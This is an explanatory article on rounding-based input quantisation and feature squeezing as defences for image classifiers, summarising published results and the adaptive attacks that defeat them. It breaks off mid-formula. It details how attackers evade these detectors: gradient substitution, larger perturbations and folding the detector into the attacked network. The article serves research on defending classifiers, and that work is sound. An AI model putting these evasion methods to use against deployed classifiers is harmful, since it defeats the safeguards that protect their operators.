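# Input quantisation and feature squeezing as defences against adversarial images, and the adaptive attacks on them

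## Adversarial examples, rounded inputs and attackers who know the defence

An image classifier takes a picture's pixel values and returns a probability for each label on a fixed list. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model give a wrong output. Input quantisation and feature squeezing defend against these inputs by processing the picture, without changing the model. Input quantisation (also called discretisation) rounds the pixel values to a smaller set of levels before classification. Feature squeezing runs the model on the original picture and on a less detailed copy, and rejects the picture if the predictions differ too much. The operation that removes the detail, usually rounding or smoothing, is called a squeezer.

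The term "adversarial example" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), in which Christian Szegedy and colleagues changed a network's predictions by altering images too slightly for people to see. The altered images also tended to fool other networks, including ones trained on different data. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) traces the problem back to work by Kearns and Li in 1988 and to studies of spam filters in 2004. The definition has barely changed since 2013, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still describes an adversarial example as a natural-looking input made by a small, well-crafted change to a real one.

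### Following the gradient

Attackers use the same tools that train the model, a loss and its gradient. The loss is a number that is large when the model is wrong. It is usually cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. Cross-entropy is about 0.1 when that probability is 90% and about 4.6 when it is 1%. A training algorithm computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's parameters (how fast the loss would change with each one) and adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss. An attacker keeps the parameters fixed, computes the gradient with respect to the pixels, and changes the pixels to increase the loss.

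Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, did this in a single step. They moved every pixel value by the same small amount ε, upwards where the gradient was positive and downwards where it was negative. Their explanation for why such small changes are enough is that the effects add up across many pixel values. A linear model multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have average magnitude m, moving every pixel value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the total by ε·m·n. For a picture from CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small colour photographs in ten classes, n is 3,072 (32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each). Random noise of the same size has far less effect because its contributions cancel on average. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that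 they are close enough to it for the same method to work. NIST mentions a different possible explanation, that models rely on features which do not match human perception.

Later attacks take many small steps. The usual one is projected gradient descent, and Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used it for both attack and training. One step looks like this:

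xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Here xₜ is the picture after t steps, y its correct label, θ the model's parameters, L the loss and α the step size. The sign function replaces each gradient entry with +1, −1 or 0, according to its sign. The projection Π moves any pixel value outside the permitted range around its original value back to the nearest edge of that range. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues permitted a change of 8 on the 0–255 scale and took steps of size 2. A pixel that starts at 100 and whose gradient stays positive therefore goes to 102, 104, 106 and 108. A fifth step would take it to 110, and the projection puts it back at 108.

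In practice, they started each run from a random point within the permitted range. When they repeated the attack from 100,000 such points on single images, the final losses clustered tightly, and they conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. The conjecture depends on gradients that point in a useful direction, which matters a good deal when inputs are rounded.

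Against an undefended network, the changes can be much smaller than 8. In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) ran the basic iterative method, which is roughly projected gradient descent without the random start, on 100 CIFAR-10 images that their network had classified correctly. The attack succeeded on 92 images with a change of 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 2 on the 0-to-255 scale, and took 0.2 seconds per image.

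### Distances and budgets

The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make, and it is meaningful only when the distance measure is specified. Papers mostly use three distances. L∞ is the largest change to any pixel value. L2 is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. L0 is the number of pixels changed, regardless of the size of each change.

An attack can change an image very little by one measure and a great deal by another, as Xu and colleagues' figures for CIFAR-10 show. The second and third rows describe attacks by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, which search for the smallest successful change, measured by a chosen distance.

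| Attack | L∞ | L2 | Share of pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative method | 0.008 | 0.368 | 99.3% |
| Carlini–Wagner, L2 version | 0.034 | 0.288 | 76.8% |
| Carlini–Wagner, L0 version | 0.650 | 2.103 | 1.9% |

The L0 attack changes about 20 of the 1,024 pixels almost completely. Rounding is unlikely to remove a change of 0.65 in a pixel's value, which is one reason Xu and colleagues also tried median smoothing, a filter that replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbours.

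For CIFAR-10 the usual budget is an L∞ distance of 8/255, or 0.031 on the 0-to-1 scale. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, write 8/256, which also rounds to 0.031. Their L2 figures cannot be compared directly with those of Xu and colleagues, because only Athalye and colleagues normalise by the number of pixels.

The perturbation budget is a proxy for human perception, which nobody can write down as a formula. It needs an upper limit because, as Mądry and colleagues point out, an attacker who can change every pixel value by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 can turn any picture into uniform grey, which no classifier can classify reliably.

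A model's robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that it still classifies correctly under a given attack and budget. Mądry and colleagues raised this figure by adversarial training, in which a model learns from adversarial examples generated as it trains. In 2017 their CIFAR-10 network reached 45.8% under 20 steps of projected gradient descent at 8/255. Adversarial training lowered its accuracy on clean images to 87.3%, from 95.2% for the same architecture with ordinary training.

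### What the attacker wants and knows

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label. A targeted attack aims for one particular label, so in the step above the attacker instead computes the loss for that label and moves the pixels to reduce it. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021) reports that targeted attacks need larger changes and succeed less often. Athalye and colleagues still used them on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, because an untargeted attack there can succeed by making the model mistake a German shepherd for a Doberman, an error that matters little for security. For a defender, resisting untargeted attacks is the stronger claim, because they are easier to carry out.

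Attackers also differ in their access to the model. A white-box attacker can see the model's parameters and compute its gradients. A query-only attacker can only submit inputs and read the outputs, which may be probabilities or just the final label. Few real attackers have white-box access, as NIST notes, but testing against white-box attackers shows how a defence performs in the worst case.

An attacker's knowledge of the model is also separate from their knowledge of the defence. A static attacker does not take the defence into account, while an adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the attack around it. An attacker can have every parameter of the classifier and still be static, so an attack described as "white-box" in a paper's abstract may not be adaptive. In their main experiments, Xu and colleagues assumed a static attacker who had full access to the trained model but did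 not know that the inputs were being squeezed.

The checklist in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) treats adaptive attacks as a basic requirement. The attacker must know how the defence works, and the attack must run against the defended system end to end. The requirement reflects earlier failures. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) recall in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* that defensive distillation, which retrains a network on another network's softened outputs, was the leading defence until Carlini and Wagner defeated it within a year. NIST describes the same pattern across the field, in which designers publish a defence that does well against weak attackers and a stronger attack then breaks it.

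### What rounding does to a pixel

Most image files store each pixel value in 8 bits, which gives 256 levels. Goodfellow and colleagues observed that these files discard anything finer than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier should not react to differences smaller than that. Input quantisation uses fewer, coarser levels, which should remove larger differences too.

For a pixel value x between 0 and 1 and a bit depth of b, the rule is

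Q(x) = round(x · (2^b − 1)) / (2^b − 1)

Multiplying by 2^b − 1 puts the permitted levels on whole numbers, and dividing by the same number after rounding returns the values to the range 0 to 1. This leaves 2^b evenly spaced levels, so with one bit every pixel value becomes 0 or 1. Accuracy on clean images falls only slightly at moderate bit depths. The CIFAR-10 network that Xu and colleagues tested scored 94.84% on the original 8-bit images, 94.55% at 5 bits and 93.11% at 4 bits.

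Rounding pixel values to 3 bits leaves eight levels: 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1. Suppose an attacker adds 8/255, or 0.031, to a pixel value of 0.30. Before the attack, 0.30 × 7 = 2.1, which rounds to 2, so the classifier receives 2/7. After it, 0.331 × 7 = 2.32, which also rounds to 2, so the classifier receives the same value.

A pixel with value 0.35 starts at the same level, since 0.35 × 7 = 2.45 rounds to 2. Adding 0.031 gives 0.381, and 0.381 × 7 = 2.67 rounds to 3. The classifier receives 3/7 instead of 2/7, so rounding has enlarged the change from 0.031 to 0.143, more than four times the original. The two pixels differ only in how close they are to the threshold at 2.5/7, or 0.357.

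If pixel values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, an upward push of 0.031 would carry about 22% of them over one of the seven thresholds, and each of those would jump by 0.143. The average change across all pixels would then be 0.031, the same as the original push. Rounding therefore concentrates the change in fewer pixels without reducing its average size. An attacker who knows the thresholds can do better than pushing every value in the same direction, because about 44% of the values lie within 0.031 of a threshold, either above or below it.

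Pixel values in real images are not spread evenly, which sometimes helps the defender. In MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, almost all pixels are near black or near white, far from one-bit rounding's threshold of 0.5. When Xu and colleagues attacked MNIST images with the one-step gradient method, changing pixels by up to 0.302, one-bit rounding raised accuracy from 54% to 92%.

Rounding a network's weights, which engineers do to save memory and computation, is a different technique from rounding its inputs. However, a related experiment on a network's internal values showed the same double effect. In *Defensive Quantization*, Lin, Gan and Han (2019) rounded the outputs of a network's first layer to 3 bits and compared them for clean and attacked CIFAR-10 images. Rounding brought the two sets of outputs closer together for input changes up to about 3/255 and drove them further apart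 for larger changes.

### Gradients that vanish while the examples remain

Rounding also disables the basic gradient attack, because the derivative of Q(x) is zero almost everywhere. Q(x) is constant between thresholds and jumps at each threshold, where it has no derivative. At 3 bits, there are only seven thresholds in the whole range. The attack fails because it has no useful gradient to follow, which has little to do with whether the model is safe.

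By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to the original pixels is the gradient at the rounded picture multiplied by the derivative of Q, which is zero. In projected gradient descent, sign(0) is 0, so xₜ₊₁ equals xₜ and the attack stays at its starting point. Someone who tests the defence this way will measure a robust accuracy close to the clean accuracy and may well conclude that the defence is secure.

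This is gradient masking, which makes gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples themselves. At the pixel value of 0.35, for example, the derivative is zero, yet increasing the pixel by 0.031 changes the classifier's input by 0.143. Athalye and colleagues use the narrower term "shattered gradients" when the cause is a non-differentiable step such as rounding. An attacker can get round the masking by gradient substitution, which uses the real defence in the forward pass and a differentiable substitute in the backward pass. They can also build the attack on an undefended copy of the model, or query the model without using gradients.

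Athalye and colleagues list several signs of gradient masking in test results. A white-box attacker has all the information a query-only attacker has and more, so if the query-only attack does better, the defence is probably masking its gradients. Masking is also likely if a many-step attack does worse than a single-step one, or if random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack found none. An attack with no limit on perturbation size should always succeed, so a lower success rate means it is failing to find examples that must exist.

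### Classifying the rounded picture, or comparing it with the original

A defender can use rounding in two ways, and results for one do not carry over to the other. The first is to classify the rounded image and return that label, which succeeds if the label is correct despite the attack. Xu and colleagues found that 4-bit rounding raised accuracy from 2.27% to 44.82% across eleven static attacks on CIFAR-10.

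They did not recommend relying on it, and gave a counterexample that uses one-bit rounding and a picture in which every pixel value is either 0.49 or 0.51. A person sees a plain grey rectangle. Rounding turns each 0.49 black and each 0.51 white, so the attacker can hide any black-and-white image in the grey and the classifier will receive it at full contrast.

The second use is detection, where the defender classifies both the original and rounded pictures and rejects the input if the L1 score, the sum of absolute differences between the two vectors of probabilities, is too high. According to Xu and colleagues, the grey rectangle fails this test easily. Detection does not recover the right label, so it suits systems that can respond safely to a rejected input, such as their example of a drone that returns to base. An attacker can fool a classifier of rounded pictures with any picture it gets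 wrong after rounding, but to evade detection the attacker needs a picture that the model gets wrong before rounding and in nearly the same way afterwards.

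## Feature squeezing as a detector of adversarial images

The choice of squeezer determines how hard that comparison is to pass. If the operation barely alters the picture, the attacker's changes survive it and the two predictions agree. If it alters the picture too much, the predictions also differ on clean images, and the system wrongly rejects them. Xu and colleagues looked for operations that avoid both problems and need little computation, and presented the results in February 2018 at NDSS, a security conference in San Diego.

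### Three ways to remove detail

Bit-depth reduction, the rounding rule given earlier, removes far more from a colour picture than from a grey one because a colour pixel has three values. Going from 8 bits to 1 leaves a grey pixel with 1/128 of its possible values and a colour pixel with about one in two million. Xu and colleagues could therefore round MNIST digits to a single bit with almost no visible effect, but colour photographs lost quality when they used fewer than 4 bits.

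For median smoothing, Xu and colleagues usually used a 2×2 window and took the larger of its two middle values. Smoothing of this kind works when the altered pixels are scattered. Suppose three neighbouring pixels have the values 0.20, 0.22 and 0.25, and an attacker has raised the fourth from 0.21 to 0.95. The middle values are 0.22 and 0.25, so the filter returns 0.25, which almost removes the attacker's change. If the attacker had also raised the 0.25 to 0.95, the middle values would be 0.22 and 0.95, and the filter would return 0.95.

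Non-local means takes a small patch of the image, searches a wider area for similar patches, and replaces the original with a weighted average of them. Averaging tends to cancel noise, which differs from patch to patch, while preserving edges that the patches share. Xu and colleagues write the filter's three settings as a triple, so 13-3-2 means a 13×13 search area, 3×3 patches and a filter strength of 2. They did not use the filter on MNIST, where similar patches are hard to find.

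### Small changes everywhere, large changes in a few places

Xu and colleagues tested which squeezer removes which kind of change by attacking 100 correctly classified images from each dataset in up to eleven ways. Three attacks were untargeted: the one-step fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the basic iterative method (BIM), and DeepFool, which repeatedly treats the network as linear and moves the image towards the nearest boundary between labels. The other eight came from four targeted methods, each aimed once at the next label in the list and once at the label with the lowest predicted probability. These methods were the L∞, L2 and L0 versions of the Carlini–Wagner attack, and JSMA, which ranks pixels by their influence on the target label and heavily changes the most influential ones.

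All eleven attacks ran on CIFAR-10. The MNIST tests used ten because DeepFool produced unrecognisable images, and the ImageNet tests used nine because JSMA needed more memory than the test machine had. None of the attacks was adapted to feature squeezing.

The results for CIFAR-10 show the difference clearly. The two Carlini–Wagner columns give the versions aimed at the next label.

| Squeezer | Accuracy, L2 attack | Accuracy, L0 attack | Average, eleven attacks | Accuracy, clean images |
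|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 2.27% | 94.84% |
| Rounding to 5 bits | 40% | 0% | 20.55% | 94.55% |
| Rounding to 4 bits | 84% | 7% | 44.82% | 93.11% |
| Non-local means (11-3-4) | 84% | 11% | 53.00% | 91.18% |
| Median smoothing (2×2) | 87% | 88% | 77.27% | 89.29% |

Rounding to 4 bits works well against the L2 attack, which spreads small changes over most of the picture. It does almost nothing against the L0 attack, which shifts a few pixels by several rounding levels. A median filter removes these larger changes well because they resemble salt-and-pepper noise, which consists of isolated black and white specks. Non-local means also does badly against the L0 attack, possibly because a patch with one very wrong pixel no longer resembles any other patch.

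The contrast is greater on MNIST. One-bit rounding raised accuracy from 0% to 100% against the L∞ version of Carlini–Wagner, because a change of up to 0.30 cannot move a pixel value below 0.20 or above 0.80 across the threshold at 0.5. Against the L0 version, which turns black pixels white, accuracy stayed at 0%. A 3×3 median filter raised it to 67% for one choice of target and 59% for the other. Wiyatno and colleagues take this pattern as a reason to combine several squeezers.

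Median smoothing reduces accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images the most, by 5.55 percentage points (about one extra error in every 18 images), though it otherwise looks like the obvious choice for that dataset. On ImageNet, where Xu and colleagues used MobileNet, a small network built for phones, the same filter lowered clean accuracy from 69.70% to 65.40% and raised average accuracy under attack from 2.78% to 68.11%. Rounding to 4 bits lowered ImageNet clean accuracy less, to 68.00%, but raised accuracy under attack only to 52.11%.

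Such simple filters do so well partly because of how the attacks work. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples*, ran all three Carlini–Wagner attacks on 1,000 images from MNIST and 1,000 from CIFAR-10. The targeted versions succeeded almost every time on undefended networks, but less than 6% of the time after 2×2 median smoothing. Xu, Evans and Qi point out that these attacks look for the smallest change that works, which made them the best attacks of their day but is also part of why they are easy to undo. This weakness does not apply to an attacker who is willing to change the image slightly more than necessary.

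Squeezing can be combined with adversarial training because squeezing changes the image, while adversarial training changes the network. Xu and colleagues tested the combination on MNIST, using a network trained by Mądry and colleagues' method for changes of up to 0.3. Against changes of up to 0.4, the adversarially trained network scored 14.84%, an ordinary network with one-bit rounding scored 87.60%, and the two defences together scored 94.21%. At 0.2 and 0.3, the adversarially trained network did better than rounding alone.

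Xu and colleagues use squeezers to detect adversarial images, rather than proposing a squeezer as a defence by itself. Their grey picture with pixel values of 0.49 and 0.51 shows why: one-bit rounding alone introduces a vulnerability that the original network did not have.

### From two predictions to an alarm

The detector runs the network once on the original picture and once on each squeezed copy. For each copy it computes the L1 score:

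score(x, x′) = Σᵢ | g(x)ᵢ − g(x′)ᵢ |

Here x is the original image, x′ the squeezed copy and g(x)ᵢ the probability that the network gives to label i. A score of 0 means that the predictions are identical, and 2 means that the network gives probability 1 to one label for the original and to a different label for the copy. With several squeezers, the detector uses the highest score. If that score is above a threshold, it rejects the image. Otherwise it returns the label for the original image, so the filters do not lower accuracy on the clean images it accepts, though it wrongly rejects some others.

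This example uses invented numbers and only three labels. The first picture is a clean photograph of a cat. The second is a cat photograph that an attacker has altered so that the network labels it "dog".

| Picture | Version | Cat | Dog | Frog | L1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Original | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | |
| | Rounded | 0.88 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| | Median-smoothed | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
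| | Non-local means | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Attacked | Original | 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.02 | |
| | Rounded | 0.10 | 0.87 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| | Median-smoothed | 0.82 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 1.60 |
| | Non-local means | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.78 |

For the median-smoothed copy of the attacked picture, the differences are 0.79, 0.80 and 0.01, which add up to 1.60. Xu and colleagues used a threshold of 1.1402 for CIFAR-10, so the detector accepts the clean picture, whose highest score is 0.30, and rejects the attacked one. Averaging the three scores would have missed the attacked picture, because their average is only 0.85. With the maximum, only one squeezer has to undo the attack, and the defender does not have to know in advance which one will. The drawback is that on clean pictures the maximum also comes from whichever squeezer did the most damage.

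Xu and colleagues set the threshold using only clean images. They computed scores for half of these images, chose a value that no more than 5% of them exceeded, and tested the detector on the other half. The detector is easy to set up because it doesn't require generating adversarial examples or training a second network. However, it slows classification, because with three squeezers the classifier has to run four times on each image.

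The threshold also shows how well a squeezer suits a dataset. Half the L1 score is the amount of probability that has moved between labels. On MNIST the threshold was 0.0029, so a shift of about 0.15 percentage points is enough to flag an image. On CIFAR-10 it was 1.1402, so 57 percentage points can move before the detector flags an image. If a network gives 75% to "cat" and 25% to "dog" on the original image, and the reverse on every squeezed copy, its answer has changed, but the score is only 1.0 and the detector accepts the image.

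One-bit rounding on CIFAR-10 is the extreme case. It damages colour photographs so badly that, for more than 5% of clean images, the model's prediction changes from nearly 100% probability for one label to nearly 100% for another. The detection threshold therefore had to be raised to 1.9997, and the detector then caught 1.3% of attacks.

### Detection rates for the joint detectors

For each dataset, Xu and colleagues tried several combinations of squeezers and reported the best. The detection rate counts only adversarial examples that fooled the network. The last column gives the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen attacked image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. It does not depend on the threshold.

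| Dataset | Squeezers | Threshold | Attacks detected | False positives | Area under ROC curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1-bit, median 2×2 | 0.0029 | 98.15% | 3.98% | 99.44% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5-bit, median 2×2, non-local means 13-3-2 | 1.1402 | 84.53% | 4.93% | 95.74% |
| ImageNet | 5-bit, median 2×2, non-local means 11-3-4 | 1.2128 | 85.94% | 8.33% | 94.24% |

The false-positive rate on ImageNet far exceeded the 5% target. The ImageNet threshold was estimated from about 450 clean images, which is a small sample for finding where the top 5% of scores begins. Setting a threshold with a dependable false-positive rate would require a much larger sample, drawn from the kind of images the system will process in use.

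Combining squeezers helped most on MNIST, where one-bit rounding alone caught 90.3% of attacks but missed many of the L0 ones. On CIFAR-10, median smoothing alone caught 83.6%, and adding the other two squeezers raised this by less than one point. The combination uses 5-bit rounding, although 4-bit rounding works better alone, because a gentler squeezer rarely produces the highest score on a clean image and so barely raises the detection threshold.

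Xu and colleagues set the detection threshold without using adversarial examples, but they chose the combination of squeezers that worked best across the same attacks whose detection rates they report. The reported rates are therefore probably a little higher than the detector would achieve on other attacks.

The detectors also flagged between 20% and 25% of failed adversarial examples, which had not changed the network's answer. Xu and colleagues count this as an advantage because an attacker who tries many images against an online service may trigger the detector before finding one that works, and the operator can then block the account.

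### Where detection fails against static attackers

The joint detector has high average detection rates on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet but performs poorly against two attacks, FGSM and BIM. It caught only 20.8% of successful FGSM examples and 55.0% of successful BIM examples on CIFAR-10, and 43.4% and 64.4% on ImageNet. Both attacks are among the oldest and fastest, taking a fraction of a second per image, whereas the L∞ version of Carlini–Wagner took more than three minutes. The CIFAR-10 average is high partly because six of the eleven attacks were versions of Carlini–Wagner, and the detector caught at least 98% of each.

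Xu and colleagues suspected that FGSM and BIM escape because they make larger changes, while their squeezers suit small ones. Their own measurements on CIFAR-10 support this for FGSM but not for BIM:

| Attack | Average L∞ change | Average L2 change | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.016 | 0.863 | 20.8% |
| BIM | 0.008 | 0.368 | 55.0% |
| Carlini–Wagner L∞, next label | 0.012 | 0.446 | 98.1% |
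| Carlini–Wagner L∞, least likely label | 0.014 | 0.527 | 100% |

BIM made smaller changes than either version of Carlini–Wagner, by both measures, but still escaped detection far more often. Another possible reason is that BIM keeps increasing the loss for as long as it runs, while Carlini–Wagner keeps its changes as small as it can. BIM's examples might then lie further from the boundary with the correct label, where a little smoothing does not restore that label. The confidence figures fit this explanation on ImageNet but not on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, the network gave BIM's wrong labels an average probability of 99.71%, against 81% to 90% for the L∞ Carlini–Wagner examples, while on CIFAR-10 BIM's examples had the lower confidence. Xu and colleagues left the question open.

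Aldahdooh and colleagues tested the detector again in 2021 with the same squeezers, a false-positive rate of about 5% and attackers who did not know about it. On MNIST it did nearly as well as before, with an average detection rate of 94.61% across white-box attacks. The average was only 43.9% on CIFAR-10, 35.07% on SVHN (house numbers cropped from street photographs) and 28.55% on Tiny-ImageNet (small photographs in 200 classes).

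The CIFAR-10 results by budget are more informative than the averages. Against projected gradient descent with an L2 limit, detection fell from 73.6% at a budget of 0.25 to 45.4% at 0.5. With an L∞ limit of 8/255, the usual budget for this dataset, it was 8.2%, and at 16/255 it was 0.2%. BIM gave almost the same figures. (FGSM did not follow the pattern: detection stayed around 30% to 35% as its budget grew.)

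Bigger changes to an image are harder to detect because the L1 score measures whether squeezing alters the prediction. A strong enough change survives the squeezing, so the network gives the same wrong answer for every version of the image. At 16/255, the detector rejected about 5% of clean images but only 0.2% of attacked ones.

Aldahdooh and colleagues used a smaller network than Xu and colleagues, with 89.11% accuracy on clean images, so the results are not strictly comparable. Even so, the difference in perturbation sizes probably accounts for much of the gap. The BIM examples in the original test changed pixel values by about 2/255, a quarter of what later work usually allows. The 84.53% for CIFAR-10 therefore applies to very small changes, and an attacker who doesn't know the detector exists can defeat it by allowing larger changes in an ordinary attack. Attackers who do know can target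 the L1 score directly, as Warren He and colleagues did in 2017. Xu and colleagues tested that attack and responded to it in their NDSS paper.

### What a 5% false-positive rate means in use

The test sets held equal numbers of clean and attacked pictures. Real traffic does not, and Xu and colleagues chose their threshold with this in mind, since they expected most inputs to be benign. Even a rate of about 5% produces a lot of false alarms when attacks are rare. If r is the share of pictures that someone has attacked, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are genuine is

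d·r / ( d·r + f·(1 − r) )

With the CIFAR-10 figures of 84.53% and 4.93%, a system that handles 10,000 pictures would see roughly the following:

| Attacked pictures | Attacks caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,227 | 247 | 94% |
| 100 | 85 | 488 | 15% |
| 10 | 8.5 | 493 | 1.7% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 493 | 0.2% |

If ten in every 10,000 pictures were attacks, someone checking the alarms would look at about 59 pictures for each real attack. Genuine alarms outnumber false ones only when more than about 5.5% of all pictures are adversarial, and few services are likely to see that rate outside a sustained attack.

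A higher threshold reduces false alarms but misses more attacks. Xu and colleagues measured this trade-off when they compared their detector with MagNet, which also compares predictions but filters the picture with a trained network. When they matched MagNet's false-positive rate of 1.28% on CIFAR-10, their detection rate fell to 61.88%, compared with 50.46% for MagNet. At that threshold, in the case with ten attacks, false alarms would fall from 493 to 128 and attacks caught from 8.5 to 6.2, so fewer than 5% of alarms would be genuine.

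Setting the threshold to allow more false positives makes a detector look better than it would be in use. In their note on the Carlini–Wagner attacks, Xu and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest detection accuracy on one half of a balanced set of images, and measured the results on the other half. They detected 95.27% of attacks on CIFAR-10, but with a false-positive rate of 20.27%, or more than 2,000 false alarms per 10,000 legitimate images. Some later comparisons accept a similar rate. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) uses feature squeezing as a baseline, with 2×2 median smoothing and a threshold set for 20% false positives, so its detection rates for the method are not comparable with those measured at 5%.

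The detector also tends to wrongly reject clean images that the network was already unsure about, because their labels change easily when a filter removes some detail. Xu and colleagues blamed the 20.27% false alarm rate on their classifier, which was right on only 78.3% of clean CIFAR-10 images and gave unstable predictions for many of them. In a medical scan, the filter might remove the detail that the diagnosis depends on.

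## Adaptive attacks on feature squeezing and its authors' reply

Feature squeezing uses several squeezers so that one can catch what another misses. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested whether such combinations are much stronger than their parts when the attacker knows about them. The group was at the University of California, Berkeley, and included Nicholas Carlini, co-designer of the Carlini–Wagner attacks. They attacked an early version of the detector, first one squeezer at a time and then as a whole, with full access to the network and the defence. From each dataset they took 100 random test images and kept those that the network classified correctly. They counted any wrong label as a success and measured how much an attack changed the images by their average L2 distance from the originals.

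### Getting past a single squeezer

The attack looks for an altered picture x′ that minimises

loss(x′) = ‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · J(F(x′), y)

The first term is the squared L2 distance from the original picture x. F(x′) denotes the network's logits, the raw scores that it converts into probabilities, and J is a penalty that stays high while the network still gives its highest score to the correct label y. The constant c sets how much misclassification counts relative to distance. This is the Carlini–Wagner L2 method, which the attack adapts to each squeezer.

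Rounding gives the optimiser no useful gradient, so He and colleagues ran it on the network without rounding. After each step, the attack rounded the current picture and checked whether the network misclassified the result. They ran the search several times, each from a different random change to the original, and kept the picture closest to the original that was still misclassified after rounding. The gradient does not lead towards such pictures, so the method depends on finding one by chance, and He and colleagues say that it is not guaranteed to work in general.

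Median smoothing was easier to attack. The filter's output is always the value of some nearby pixel, so a gradient can pass back to that pixel. The attackers made the filter the first step of the network and ran the usual attack.

| Squeezer | Dataset | Success | Average L2 change | Average L2 change, no defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding to 1 bit | MNIST | 100% | 3.86 | 1.38 |
| Rounding to 2 bits | MNIST | 99% | 1.69 | 1.38 |
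| Rounding to 3 bits | MNIST | 100% | 1.43 | 1.38 |
| Median, 2×2 | MNIST | 100% | 1.57 | 1.38 |
| Median, 3×3 | MNIST | 100% | 1.29 | 1.38 |
| Median, 5×5 | MNIST | 100% | 0.612 | 1.38 |
| Rounding to 3 bits | CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0.945 | 0.214 |
| Median, 2×2 | CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0.205 | 0.214 |

One-bit rounding almost triples the change needed on MNIST, because a black or white pixel must move about half the range to cross the threshold. An L2 change of 3.86 can move about 60 of the 784 pixels that far. With 3-bit rounding, the benefit nearly disappears. On CIFAR-10, 3-bit rounding more than quadruples the change needed, but an L2 change of 0.945 spread evenly over 3,072 pixel values is only about 4 per value on the 0-to-255 scale.

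Smoothing adds almost no protection against adaptive attacks. Compared with no defence, the 2×2 filter forces the attacker to make a 14% larger change to the image on MNIST, but a slightly smaller change is enough on CIFAR-10. The 5×5 filter more than halves the change needed, probably because it already damages the digit. Median smoothing was the best single squeezer against static attacks on CIFAR-10, but that ranking is a poor guide to its value against an attacker who includes it in the search.

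He and colleagues also tried searching directly among rounded pictures, using a technique called Gumbel-Softmax. The attack gives each pixel a probability for every permitted level, draws a picture from these probabilities and feeds it to the network. Gumbel-Softmax replaces the random draw with a smooth approximation, so the gradient can adjust the probabilities. The attack succeeded on every image but made larger changes, with an average L2 distance of 7.49 for one-bit MNIST and 2.32 for 3-bit CIFAR-10. Most of the CIFAR-10 figure comes from rounding, since rounding the original images alone moves them by 2.27. The method could still help against defences where checking after each step finds no adversarial image.

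### Fooling the whole detector

The early detector ran the network on the original, rounded and smoothed versions of each picture, and used the largest L1 distance between any two of the three predictions as its score. To beat it, the attacker needs a picture that the network gets wrong in nearly the same way all three times.

He and colleagues ran two copies of the network, one on the plain picture and one on the smoothed one, and gave the optimiser gradients from both with equal weight. They could not get a gradient from the rounded picture, so they used it only in the check after each step. The attack kept a picture if the network misclassified it and its L1 score was below 0.3076, the threshold that Xu and colleagues had found most accurate on MNIST.

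The attack succeeded on every image from both datasets. On MNIST, against one-bit rounding and a 2×2 median filter, the average L2 change was 4.76, which is 23% more than for rounding alone and equivalent to turning about 23 pixels from black to white. On CIFAR-10, against 3-bit rounding and the same filter, the average L2 change was 0.601, which is less than 3 per pixel value on the 0-to-255 scale if spread evenly. The attacked CIFAR-10 images had an average L1 score of 0.168, compared with 0.225 for clean images, so they were less suspicious by the detector's measure.

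Fooling the full CIFAR-10 detector took a smaller average change (0.601) than fooling rounding alone (0.945). This is odd, because a picture that passes the detector with a confident wrong label must keep that label after rounding, so it also fools rounding alone. The search against rounding must therefore have missed closer examples, and the gradient from the smoothed picture probably helped the search against the detector find them. All of these averages are upper limits on the change an attacker needs, and a better search could lower them.

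### Why combining weak detectors adds little

When a detector has a usable gradient, an attacker can combine the detector and classifier into one model. Carlini and Wagner had done this by treating "adversarial" as one more label, and He and colleagues used the same construction against a combination of three published detectors for CIFAR-10, which raised an alarm if any of the three did. The first, by Gong and colleagues, was a separate network trained to tell clean images from attacked ones. The second, by Metzen and colleagues, was trained to do the same from the classifier's inner layers. The third, by Feinman and colleagues, measured how typical an image's final hidden-layer activations were of clean data.

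Let D(x) be the highest of the three detectors' outputs, where a positive value means an alarm, and let F(x)ᵢ be the classifier's logit for label i. The new network G keeps the N original logits and adds one more:

G(x)_{N+1} = (D(x) + 1) · maxᵢ F(x)ᵢ

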